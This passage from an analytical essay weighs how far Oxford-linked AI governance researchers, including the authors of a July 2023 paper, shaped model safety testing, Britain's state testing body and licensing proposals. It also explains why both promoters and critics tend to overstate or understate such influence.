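The researchers' best claim to credit is on testing. Dafoe, Shevlane and others described which abilities to test for and what to do with the results, and the British government organised the main safety tests in its guidance for the Bletchley summit in much the same way. Several of these researchers worked at the companies that would run the tests. But Anthropic had said in March 2023 that it planned to let an outside organisation evaluate its models, and OpenAI had already had outsiders test GPT-4. Leading companies would probably have done some testing without GovAI's advice.

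Most of the credit the Oxford researchers can be given for the state testing body comes from Jade Leung's work there, since the July paper contained little about such a body. Britain would have had one without her, because ministers had committed £100 million and appointed a chair before she arrived. But it might have been worse, as she led much of the technical work and few people had her knowledge of both government policy and a leading AI company.

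Licensing is the proposal most closely associated with the July paper and the one for which the Oxford researchers deserve the least credit or blame. Matheny, Alstott, Muehlhauser and Altman had all called for it by the middle of May. But the paper explained how a licence for deployment would differ from one for development, which was useful to anybody drafting a law, though Congress didn't pass one.

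### Why accounts of influence differ

Research groups have to persuade donors that their work matters, so they tend to describe a policy they recommended as one they caused. CSET's claim about the CHIPS Act and Matheny's remark to RAND's staff about export controls may both be true, but a group has little reason to mention other organisations that gave the same official the same advice.

Critics exaggerate too, because a small group with great power makes a better story than a dozen separate causes. Examples include Stilgoe's claim about OpenAI and Politico's description of a network as largely dominating British work on advanced AI.

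It is also easy to look back and find former colleagues who got important jobs. The July paper had 24 authors, who thanked another 34 people for their help, including Dafoe, Heim, Muehlhauser and Helen Toner. If each of these 58 people independently had a 5 percent chance of later getting an influential government post, the chance that at least one of them would get one is 1 − 0.95^58, or about 95 percent. A fair test would start with everyone who worked at GovAI by a certain date and compare their careers with those of similar researchers elsewhere. GovAI hasn't published the figures needed for this.

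The participants have mostly been modest. Muehlhauser wrote that none of his 12 ideas was original to him and that experts had begun drafting details for most of them. Anderljung valued the July paper mainly for bringing so many organisations together. Such a coalition can matter a great deal without proposing anything new, because an official who might ignore a recommendation from one think tank may take it more seriously when people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several universities have signed it.

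Modest claims of influence are not always reliable either. After Politico's reports in the autumn of 2023, a connection to effective altruism became a political liability in Washington, so people had reason to play down their contacts. Much advice to governments is also private, as Alstott meant his licensing proposal to be. Researchers at GovAI may have sent officials drafts that were never made public.
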